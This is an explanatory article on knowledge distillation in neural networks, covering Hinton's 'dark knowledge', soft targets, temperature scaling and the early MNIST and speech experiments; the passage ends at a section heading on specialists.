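# Dark knowledge and distillation: how soft targets and fine-tuning bring out what a trained network knows

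## Where the idea of dark knowledge came from

Dark knowledge is Geoffrey Hinton's name for the information in the probabilities that a trained neural network gives to wrong answers. For a photograph of a BMW, a network may give "BMW" a probability very close to 1 and still give "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". Distillation is a way of training a second network, the student, on all the probabilities that a first network, the teacher, produces. Engineers mostly use it to get small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. The idea also bears on how much a trained network knows beyond what its top answer shows, and what it takes to bring that knowledge out.

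### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

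The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The exponential turns these differences into ratios of probabilities, so a class whose logit is 10 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable.

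Training normally starts from labelled examples. The label works as a hard target: a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. A formula called cross-entropy measures how far the network's probabilities $q$ are from the targets $t$:

$$C = -\sum_i t_i \log q_i$$

With a hard target, every term is zero except the one for the correct class, which is $-\log q$. This is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter this number, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next examples.

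The formula doesn't distinguish among wrong answers. Two networks that both give the correct answer, "dog", a probability of 0.9 get the same score, whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "fox" or to "pizza". In *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a July 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, Oriol Vinyals, who worked on distillation with Hinton at Google, used the same pair of mistakes to describe this weakness.

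Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a case that shows why this is much faster than training from scratch. Google had an image classifier with 15,000 classes that had taken about six months to train. Hinton and colleagues copied its weights into a set of "specialist" networks and trained each one a little further, drawing half its examples from one group of easily confused classes, such as kinds of bridge. The specialists took a few days to train because each already had general-purpose feature detectors, which the extra training only had to adjust.

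A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Teaching slides from Stanford University show how to use these probabilities for ordinary classification. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a favourable remark, one gives the model text ending "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. In basic training on text, the hard target is the token that came next in the original document.

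### From ensembles to distillation

The method grew out of a practical nuisance. A dependable way to improve almost any classifier is to train many of them on the same data and average their predictions, because different models make different errors. Such an ensemble is slow and costly to run, since every input has to go through every member. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a way round this under the name "model compression". They ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, recorded the scores it produced, and trained a single modest network to reproduce those scores. The small networks had a thousand times fewer weights than the ensembles and were often just as accurate, according to Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the 2014 paper that took the method up again. (Jürgen Schmidhuber claims a still earlier precursor: Schmidhuber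 (2019), in *Deep Learning*, points to work of 1991 on training one network to imitate another, then under the name of "collapsing" or "compressing".)

Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones to learn why deep networks performed better, rather than to save computation. Nobody knew for certain whether shallow networks were unable to represent the better solutions or merely failed to find them. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units had a phoneme error rate of 23.1% when trained on the correct labels. A single-hidden-layer network with about the same number of weights, trained on the averaged outputs of nine deep networks, got 21.6%. That was marginally better than the 21.9% of a three-layer network of similar size trained on the labels. All three networks were trained on the same recordings, and the mimic was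 given no labels. A shallow network of that size could therefore represent the better solution, but training on labels had failed to find it.

A 2016 follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, reports that the trick works less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In its experiments, students needed several convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image) to do well, even with a very accurate teacher to copy. But the TIMIT result establishes that changing the targets can make a difference when the data and the size of the network stay the same.

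Ba and Caruana also had the student match the teacher's logits rather than its probabilities, for a reason close to the idea of dark knowledge. If a teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, the softmax turns them into probabilities of roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student that minimises cross-entropy against these probabilities will learn almost entirely from the third. In the logits, the gap between the first and second classes is as large as the gap between the second and third, and a student that minimises the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's has to get both gaps right.

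Hinton named this neglected information "dark knowledge" in talks in 2014. In his abstract for one of them, printed in BayLearn's *Keynotes*, he calls the 2006 paper "widely ignored" and writes that its method works because most of what an ensemble has learned is in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. Quanta Magazine explains the name as an analogy with dark matter, and Hinton describes the knowledge in his abstract as practically invisible in the class probabilities. The slides, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Dark knowledge*, set out a new technique for making it visible, which divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. The 2015 paper describes the technique at length under the name "distillation" and credits Caruana and his collaborators with pioneering a version of it. The phrase "dark knowledge" does not occur in the paper, although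 later authors regularly cite it for the term. A conference rejected the paper, but by July 2025 it had more than 25,000 citations.

### Knowledge as a function

Hinton and colleagues suggest that the idea was held back because people tended to identify what a network has learned with the particular values of its weights. That view makes it hard to see how knowledge could move between networks of different shapes, because the weights of a large network have no counterparts in a small one. The difficulty is even clearer with an ensemble of ten networks, which has ten sets of weights and no obvious way to merge them.

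They instead treat the knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs. An ensemble of ten networks computes a single function, which takes an image and returns one averaged list of probabilities. Anyone who has the ensemble can compute its output for any image, labelled or not, and use that output as a training target for a network of any design. The inputs used for this training are called the transfer set, and the ensemble's full probability distributions serve as soft targets in place of the ones and zeros of ordinary labels.

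In Hinton's abstract, the ensemble gives a picture of a BMW a probability of one in a billion of being a garbage truck. Suppose it gives "carrot" one in a trillion. Both numbers are too small to matter in practice or to affect a test of accuracy, yet the first is a thousand times the second. Training pushed the probability of "BMW" up and everything else down, and the ranking of the wrong answers emerged as a side effect, presumably because cars and garbage trucks activate many of the same internal features and carrots do not. The hard target for the same picture is zero for both garbage truck and carrot.

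Such a ratio helps the student because the purpose of training is to do well on new inputs, and the ratios of wrong answers are evidence of how the teacher will treat inputs outside its training data. For example, the teacher is much more likely to mistake a blurred photograph of a BMW, taken from behind, for some other vehicle than for a vegetable. Hinton and colleagues point out that labels don't show how to generalise but a good teacher's outputs do, so the student can learn to generalise in the teacher's way. Soft targets can also carry more information, according to the slides. A hard target that picks one class out of $N$ can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is under 14 bits for Google's 15,000 classes, while a soft target supplies a separate number for every class.

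This does not make the student a copy of the teacher. The teacher's function covers every possible input, but the student is trained to match it only on the transfer set, so the two networks may agree there and still differ on other inputs. Defining knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs also leaves out anything inside the teacher that never affects its outputs.

### Three levels of knowledge

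One might look for what a network has learned in three places: its top answer, its full output distribution, and its weights and activations.

Most tests score only a model's top answer, the class or token with the highest probability, which can be a poor guide to the full distribution. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, on factual questions from the DBpedia database. The correct answer came first only 17.2% of the time, but it was among the five highest-scoring candidates 57.9% of the time. Counting the top five is a generous standard, but with about 128,000 tokens to choose from, a rate that high is very unlikely to be luck.

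Activations can hold much more information than the output distribution. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared all three levels in one experiment at Apple. They showed vision-language models (which take images as well as text) pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere, so each answer was a single bit. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict some property from a set of numbers, on different parts of the model's computation. Probes on the activations could recover nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. Probes on only the "Yes" and "No" logits recovered little beyond whether noise had degraded the picture. When the researchers included more of the high-scoring logits, probes could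 also recover the sphere's material and size and, to some degree, facts about the other objects. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

The last step of the computation partly explains the gap. A language model converts its final activations into logits by multiplying them by a large matrix, and some directions in activation space hardly affect the result. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) follows earlier work by Cancedda in calling these directions the "dark space". Despite the similar name, the dark space is different from Hinton's dark knowledge, which is in the output probabilities, however tiny.

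There is a similar gap in factual knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that can be read more accurately from a model's activations with a probe than from its token probabilities. The weights may also support abilities that don't appear in the answers or the probabilities under ordinary prompting, but do appear after a little fine-tuning.

Hinton used "dark knowledge" to mean the knowledge in a network's output distribution, and many later papers keep that meaning. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) places dark knowledge in the logits of the wrong responses, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, define it as the similarity structure in the teacher's probabilities for the incorrect classes. Others soon broadened the term, after researchers found that a student could also learn by matching the teacher's intermediate layers. *Diving deeper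 into mentee networks* (2016) describes such methods as extending the dark-knowledge technique past the softmax layer, and *Highlight Every Step* (2019) applies the phrase to the intermediate features themselves. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison used it even more loosely, to describe a preference for owls that one language model passed to another through lists of numbers.

The survey *Knowledge Distillation* (2020) distinguishes "response-based" knowledge, which comes from a network's outputs, from "feature-based" knowledge, which comes from its intermediate layers. Anyone who can obtain a teacher's probabilities can train a student on them, even if the student has a quite different architecture. Matching activations requires access to the teacher's internal layers and, because the two networks' layers often differ in size, a rule for deciding what should match what.

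## How temperature makes small probabilities usable

The probabilities that carry dark knowledge are often too small to affect a student's training much. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a teacher trained on handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, its probability for "3" may be one in a million and its probability for "7" one in a billion, while another 2 may get the same two figures the other way round. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they barely change the cross-entropy.

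In an example from slides by Hinton and colleagues, a teacher shown a picture of a dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.1, "cow" $10^{-6}$ and "car" $10^{-9}$. If a student matches the teacher on dog and cat but swaps the other two, it rates "car" a thousand times as probable as "cow", yet its cross-entropy is only about 0.000007 above the minimum. The excess is about 0.0005, or 76 times as large, for a student that gets cow and car right but gives "dog" 0.89 and "cat" 0.11. Cross-entropy weights each class by its target probability, so training corrects slight errors in the large probabilities long before it corrects gross errors in the small ones.

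### Softening the probabilities

Hinton and colleagues' remedy is to divide every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which reduces a ratio of $r$ between two probabilities to $r^{1/T}$. At $T = 5$, the ratio of cow to car falls from 1,000 to about 4, and the ratio of dog to cat from 9 to about 1.6. The four probabilities change as follows.

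| Class | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Cow | 0.000001 | 0.0008 | 0.037 | 0.18 |
| Car | 0.000000001 | 0.00003 | 0.009 | 0.13 |

(The slides print softened values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005. These are only illustrative, as they don't sum to one.)

The order of the classes is the same at every temperature, but at $T = 5$, a student that swaps the probabilities of cow and car has an excess cross-entropy of about 0.039, roughly 5,600 times as much as at $T = 1$. Temperature changes how much each class counts in training. It adds no information, since anyone who has the original probabilities can calculate the softened ones.

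### The training procedure

Distillation with temperature goes like this:

1. Run the teacher on an input from the transfer set and record its logits, $v_i$. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Divide these logits by $T$ and apply the softmax. The resulting probabilities, $p_i$, are the soft target.
3. Run the student on the same input, divide its logits, $z_i$, by the same $T$ and apply the softmax to get $q_i$.
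4. Calculate the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$, and adjust the student's weights to lower it.
5. After repeating this over the whole transfer set, set the student's temperature back to 1 for normal use.

The student needs to train at the same temperature as the teacher because its temperature returns to 1 after training. If it trained at $T = 1$ on targets softened at $T = 5$, it would learn to give "dog" a probability of 0.58, far below the teacher's 0.9 at $T = 1$. When both use $T = 5$, the student can match the soft target only by reproducing the gaps between the teacher's logits, and those gaps give "dog" a probability of 0.9 at $T = 1$.

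If the correct labels are available too, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) usually has two terms:

$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, C_{\text{soft}} + (1 - \lambda)\, C_{\text{hard}}$$

Here $C_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, with both sets of probabilities computed at temperature $T$. $C_{\text{hard}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy with the correct label, computed from the same student logits at a temperature of 1. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

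Hinton and colleagues also tried mixing the labels into the soft targets, but two separate terms worked better, generally with a considerably lower weight on the hard one. They reason that a small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and that it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer. Later results make the hard term look less important. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on new photographs rose as they moved weight to the soft term, so they dropped the hard term for the rest of their experiments. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that for language models the result hardly changed with $\lambda$ above 0.5. Lower values were better only when the teacher was particularly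 weak, which is when one would expect the real data to be more useful than the teacher's predictions.

The method takes only a few lines of code, and *Knowledge Distillation Tutorial* (Chariton, 2023) gives a version for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. This version replaces the soft cross-entropy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student in the same way. In the tutorial's single run, with $T = 2$ and arbitrary weights on the two terms, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 70.11% to 70.26%, which is too small a difference to count as evidence for the method.

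### Matching logits as a special case

The factor of $T^2$ in the loss comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as one of the student's logits changes. Writing out $\log q_i$ in the soft cross-entropy, and using the fact that the $p_i$ sum to one, gives

$$C_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

The derivative with respect to one logit is then

$$\frac{\partial C_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

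Training therefore lowers a logit if the student's probability for that class is too high and raises it if the probability is too low. But at $T = 1$, once the student has brought the probability of "cow" down to $10^{-4}$, the gradient is about $10^{-4}$ whether the target is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, so the student gets almost no indication of how much further to lower the logit.

At a very high temperature, $z_i/T$ is close to zero, and for small $x$ one can replace $e^x$ with $1 + x$. With $N$ classes, the student's probabilities become

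$$q_i \approx \frac{1 + z_i/T}{N + \sum_j z_j/T}$$

The teacher's probabilities take the same form, with $v$ in place of $z$. If each network's logits sum to zero for every input, both denominators equal $N$, and the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial C_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$. The older method of minimising the squared difference between logits, which Ba and Caruana used, is therefore equivalent to distillation at a very high temperature.

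The last formula also explains the $T^2$ in the loss. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$. The other comes from the difference between $p$ and $q$, which shrinks as the temperature rises because both become more even. Raising $T$ from 5 to 20 would make the soft term's gradients about 16 times smaller and leave the hard term's unchanged. Multiplying the soft term by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant, so an experimenter can change the temperature without resetting $\lambda$.

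The derivation assumes that $T$ is large compared with the logits, but the temperatures people use often aren't. In the dog example, logits that sum to zero range from about 9.1 for "dog" to −11.5 for "car". The approximation gives "car" a negative probability at $T = 5$, but is accurate to within 0.001 for all four probabilities at $T = 100$.

The other assumption, that the logits sum to zero, matters less. Kim and colleagues worked out the limit without it. With the $T^2$ factor included, the gradient becomes

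$$\frac{1}{N}(z_i - v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j (z_j - v_j)$$

The second term subtracts the average error. The student still has to reproduce the gaps between the teacher's logits, but it can shift all its logits up or down together, which doesn't affect the softmax. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's logits did sum to nearly zero, while the student's drifted away from zero as the temperature rose. They argue that this drift makes it harder for the student to match the teacher's logits, and that minimising the squared difference directly is better. This worked better than using an infinite temperature for all five of their students, but by less than half a percentage point.

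### How much more a soft target constrains the student

With four classes, a hard label carries at most 2 bits and gives no information about how the three wrong answers compare. A soft target gives four probabilities, three of them independent because they sum to one. To match it, the student must reproduce every difference between the logits. More classes add more constraints, though these overlap considerably because the scores of similar classes tend to rise and fall together. Hinton and colleagues add that gradients vary much less between examples with soft targets than with hard labels. The student can therefore often learn from less data and take larger training steps.

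Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, turned this comparison into a theorem. They consider a teacher with a finite set $S$ of possible inputs and a finite set $A$ of possible answers, and a student that tries to estimate the teacher's probabilities from $n$ examples. In the hard-label case, each example is an input with one answer drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. The error of the best possible student, in the worst case, then shrinks in proportion to

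$$\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{n}}$$

If each example comes with all the teacher's probabilities, the error shrinks in proportion to $|S|/n$ and does not depend on the number of answers. Halving the error then takes twice as many examples, compared with four times as many when the labels are hard.

In the dog example, a student that sees only sampled answers would need around a million draws for the same picture before "cow" came up once, and far more to estimate its probability well. One soft target gives the student that probability directly, so the only remaining error comes from inputs it has never seen. Zhao and Zhu treat every input separately, so nothing learned from one picture helps with another. Their theorem therefore measures how much information the targets contain, but it doesn't cover better generalisation to new inputs, the benefit Hinton cared most about.

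### Choosing a temperature

Some of the numbers in a soft target may not be worth copying. While the teacher learns to classify dogs, its loss is almost the same whether it gives "car" a probability of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-12}$. Its training therefore hardly constrains the very negative logits, and they may be mostly noise. At a high temperature, an error in the car logit affects the student's loss as much as an equal error in the dog logit. At a lower temperature, errors in the very negative logits have little effect. This can keep the student from copying noise, but it can also keep it from learning any real knowledge those logits hold. Hinton and colleagues treated which effect matters more as an empirical question.

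Hinton and colleagues tested different temperatures on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When the student had 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. A student that small can't reproduce everything in the teacher, and Hinton and colleagues take the result as a strong sign that it does better to ignore the teacher's very negative logits.

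In later experiments on images, high temperatures have often done well. Kim and colleagues' smallest student scored 72.9% on CIFAR-100 at $T = 1$, 74.9% at $T = 5$ and 75.5% in the limit of infinite temperature. For their largest student, temperature changed the score by only about a quarter of a point. In their analysis, as $T$ approaches zero, the gradient comes to depend only on whether the teacher and student have the same top answer, so all the dark knowledge is lost. Low temperatures did work better when some of the labels in the data were wrong, presumably because the teacher's detailed outputs then included errors that the student was better off not copying.

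*A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026) tested temperatures from 1 to 40 with several teachers, students and image datasets. In long training runs, accuracy generally rose up to about $T = 10$ and then levelled off. The gains were modest. On CIFAR-100, one student's accuracy rose from 84.2% at $T = 1$ to 84.8% at $T = 10$.

By $T = 10$ the soft targets look almost uniform. The top class is less than 0.01 above the rest, and the lowest classes differ from each other by less than 0.0001. Yet students did worse when Frank and Davis removed or shuffled these differences, so even tiny differences can help. Small probabilities were a problem at $T = 1$ because errors on the likely classes swamped errors on the unlikely ones. At a high temperature all the differences are small, and larger training steps can make up for that.

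Frank and Davis also found that the best temperature depends on how the teacher was trained. High temperatures worked best with teachers that had first trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and then been fine-tuned only a little on the task. With more fine-tuning, the probabilities of the wrong classes became more nearly equal, and high temperatures lost their advantage. For teachers trained on the task from scratch, $T = 1$ was often best. Frank and Davis conclude that these teachers had learned little about how the classes relate to each other, which would mean that raising the temperature reveals little.

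This explanation was tested on two sets of bird photographs, each with 52 classes. In the first set, all the classes were also ImageNet classes, and accuracy rose with temperature. The second set replaced some general classes with finer ones, such as black vulture and king vulture instead of vulture, and accuracy fell as temperature rose. A high temperature seems to help only if the teacher has learned useful distinctions among the wrong answers.

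One of their findings is harder to interpret. With stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm whose steps are proportional to the gradient, low temperatures did better in short runs and high temperatures in long ones. The loss in their paper has no $T^2$ factor, so raising the temperature would also have made the steps smaller. A student needs longer to train with smaller steps, which may explain part of the pattern. With AdamW, which adjusts its steps to the usual size of the gradients, temperature mattered much less.

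A single temperature also softens some targets more than others. In *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026), Luong, Vo and colleagues measured the entropy of soft targets, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 4.6 when 100 classes are equally likely. With one fixed temperature on CIFAR-100, the entropy ranged from below 2 for some images to 4.5 for others. Raising the temperature from 4 to 5 for only the 5% of images with the sharpest targets improved all four students they tested, by between 0.2 and 0.8 of a percentage point. Replacing those images' soft targets with ordinary labels worked about as well.

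Luong and colleagues therefore set two temperatures for each image, one for the teacher and one for the student, each proportional to that network's largest logit. The student can then copy the pattern of the teacher's logits without copying their overall size. They report consistent gains over a fixed temperature. Frank and Davis compared several similar methods, though not this one, and none consistently beat a single shared temperature.

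For language models, the results conflict. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that, among temperatures from 0.5 to 10, $T = 1$ was best for students of every size learning to predict ordinary text. Temperatures above 3 did harm, most of all to the smallest students. Unlike a picture of a dog, which has one correct label, text often has many reasonable continuations. The paper's explanation is that the student therefore needs to learn the teacher's original probabilities.

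Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found large gains from higher temperatures when they trained small models to follow instructions. They scored each student by how closely its answers overlapped with reference answers. With the usual loss, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, the average score of a small GPT-2 model rose from 19.7 at $T = 1$ to 25.5 at the best temperature. With the "reverse" KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability, the score rose only from 23.2 to 23.7. Luong and Chen show that temperature changes the targets in the usual loss but mainly changes the size of the gradients in the reverse version. At very high temperatures, both losses turn into logit matching.

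The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. *Distillation Scaling Laws* scored students on the accuracy of their probabilities at $T = 1$. A student that can't match its teacher exactly will still have errors in its logits, and a high temperature makes those errors affect the probabilities less in training than they do in use. The other study measured overlap with a reference answer, which depends only on the text the student writes and can improve even if the student's probabilities become less accurate.

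The best temperature for the same model can also vary with the task. In *Let the Data Decide* (2026), which covers distillation on further text after a model's initial training, higher temperatures improved results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. On DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic, the sharpest targets worked best, and performance was already worse at $T = 1$. Temperature may also matter for more than accuracy, since Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) found in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that a higher temperature passes on more of the individual examples a teacher has memorised.

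## What the first experiments transferred

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested distillation on handwritten digits and on a speech recogniser from Android phones. They also outlined how it could be used on a very large collection of photographs.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues gave their teacher two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They took several measures against overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. These included dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each training example, and shifting the training images by up to two pixels in any direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units, and about half as many weights, made 146 errors when trained on the labels without any of these measures.

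The student was another network of this smaller size, trained on the original images without shifts or dropout. The only change was an extra term in the loss for matching the teacher's soft targets at $T = 20$. The student made 74 errors, 72 fewer than the earlier small network and 7 more than the teacher.

The teacher learned from the shifted images that a digit stays the same when it moves slightly. The student never saw a shifted image, yet it generalised almost as well. It was trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs for unshifted images, and training on shifted images changes those outputs too, presumably by making them depend more on the shape of the strokes and less on their exact position. The teacher was trained with both shifted images and dropout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

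Foffano, Patil and Scholman, in *The Reproduction of “Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network”*, got 58 errors for the teacher and 65 for the student. But they shifted the student's images as well as the teacher's, so their result doesn't show whether knowledge of shifts passes through soft targets. A January 2025 reimplementation of Hinton and colleagues' experiment did not shift the student's images. It got 99 errors for the teacher, 167 for the small network trained alone and 109 for the student, so distillation closed most of the gap there too.

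The slides describe a variant with no separate teacher. Hinton and colleagues first trained ten small networks independently. These networks averaged about 158 errors each and made 143 as an ensemble. They then trained each network to match both the labels and the group's average soft targets. The average fell to 126 errors per network, fewer than the ensemble of independent networks had made.

### A digit the student never saw

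In their best-known experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, but the student still had a logit for 3. It made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the test set's 1,010 examples of 3. It therefore recognised 87% of the 3s without having been trained on any.

Labels alone could not have produced this result. With no 3s in the transfer set, the hard target for 3 is always zero, so training only pushes that logit down. The 2015 paper doesn't compare training on labels with distillation when the 3s are removed, but the January 2025 reimplementation does. Its student trained on labels got 88.8% of the test set right, and its distilled student got 98.7%. A network that never answers "3" can't score above 89.9%, because 3s make up 10.1% of the test set.

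The student can learn about 3s because the soft target for every image of another digit includes a probability for 3. The teacher usually gives a higher probability of 3 to an 8 with a faint left side than to an 8 with two closed loops, and to a 5 with a rounded top than to a 5 with sharp corners. On each of about 54,000 images, training moves the student's logit for 3 towards the teacher's, so the student learns which strokes raise that logit and which lower it. A real 3 has many strokes that raise it and few that lower it, so its logit for 3 is high.

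Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, a constant added to that digit's logit whatever the input, was much too low. The student had learned this low bias because the teacher gave 3 a low probability on nearly every image in the transfer set. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s. The student then classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly but made 22 more errors on the other digits.

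They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set itself, which makes the corrected figures somewhat optimistic. But the student must already have learned to recognize 3s, because raising the bias adds the same amount to the logit for 3 on every image and so can't improve its ability to distinguish which images look more like a 3.

A later reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, set the bias without using the test set. It raised the bias until the student's average probability for 3, over a sample of the full training set, matched the digit's actual share of 10.2%. Raising the bias by 2.7 increased the accuracy of this student, which had learned from soft targets alone, from 91.9% to 97.8% on the test 3s, about the same as the teacher's 97.4%. The method requires knowing how common 3s are, but no labels for individual images. Without any correction,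 Foffano and colleagues also got about 92% of the 3s right.

Hinton and colleagues then limited the transfer set to 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test set wrong, compared with about 80% for a network that could only answer "7" or "8". Lowering the biases for those two digits by 7.6 reduced the errors to 13.2%. They again tuned the correction on the test set, and it had a much larger effect here. Still, the student could recognise most examples of eight digits it had never seen, having learned only from the teacher's outputs for 7s and 8s.

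Behrens and Zdeborová tested where the information about a missing class comes from. They used random inputs with random labels in 100 classes, so the teacher could only memorise them, and measured the student on examples that the teacher had seen and the student had not. Removing one class's examples from the student's training data hardly affected its accuracy on that class. That accuracy collapsed when they kept the examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft targets for all other classes' examples. In that setting, the student learned more about a class from the soft targets of other classes than from the class's own examples.

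*Subclass Distillation* (2020) goes further and withholds the distinction that the student is supposed to learn. It divides MNIST into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and trains the teacher to form its own five subclasses within each. The student was trained only on the relative probabilities of the subclasses inside each class, which do not show which class is more probable, yet it chose the wrong class for only 2.06% of images. An ordinary student of the same kind had an error rate of 1.57%.

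### Speech recognition

MNIST is small and easy, so the speech experiments were a more serious test. The network was a slightly outdated version of the one in Android voice search, with eight hidden layers and about 85 million weights. For each frame, about a hundredth of a second of the recording, it assigned probabilities to 14,000 classes, each representing part of a speech sound. A separate program combined these probabilities with a model of likely word sequences to produce a transcript. The training data was about 2,000 hours of English, or 700 million frames.

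Hinton and colleagues trained ten such networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of test frames correctly, and the ensemble classified 61.1%. They then distilled the ensemble into one network the same size as each member, giving equal weight to the soft and hard terms of the loss. The distilled network reached 60.8%, which kept about six-sevenths of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation.

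The word error rate, which matters more to users, fell only from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the distilled network. Hinton and colleagues say the improvement was small because the networks were trained on frames, while the error rate measures words. The test set had about 23,000 words, so the difference is around 46 words, which is too few to tell whether the distilled network kept all of the ensemble's gain.

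Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, distilled an ensemble of eight language models into a single model of the same size as each member. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, close to the figure for speech. But this student was trained on a mix of the original text and text generated by the ensemble, not on the ensemble's probabilities. A student can therefore get most of an ensemble's benefit without soft targets, at least if the ensemble can generate plenty of text.

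### Learning from 3% of the data

In the other speech experiment, Hinton and colleagues used a single network trained on all the data as the teacher and gave new networks of the same size only 3% of the data, about 20 million frames.

| Training | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, all the data | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Labels, 3% of the data | 67.3% | 44.5% |
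| Soft targets, 3% of the data | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With labels alone, the network overfitted badly. Its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so Hinton and colleagues had to stop training early. When trained on soft targets and, according to the slides, the labels as well, the network settled at 57.0% without early stopping.

The teacher had learned from all 2,000 hours, and its soft targets passed on to the student some of what it had learned from the other 97% of the data. The result therefore shows that a trained network's knowledge can be passed on with few examples, but not that 3% of the data would be enough to learn the task without a teacher.

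Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found the same pattern in images and text. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised a student's accuracy from 35% to 61% when the student had a tenth of the teacher's data, but by only 2 points when it had all of the data. When students had more data than the teacher, they did better with ordinary labels. Replacing the soft targets with the teacher's top answers reduced the gains, most of all when data was scarce. When Lanzillotta and colleagues included the computation used to run the teacher, distillation was less efficient than ordinary training for two of the three language-model teachers they tried.

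### Specialists

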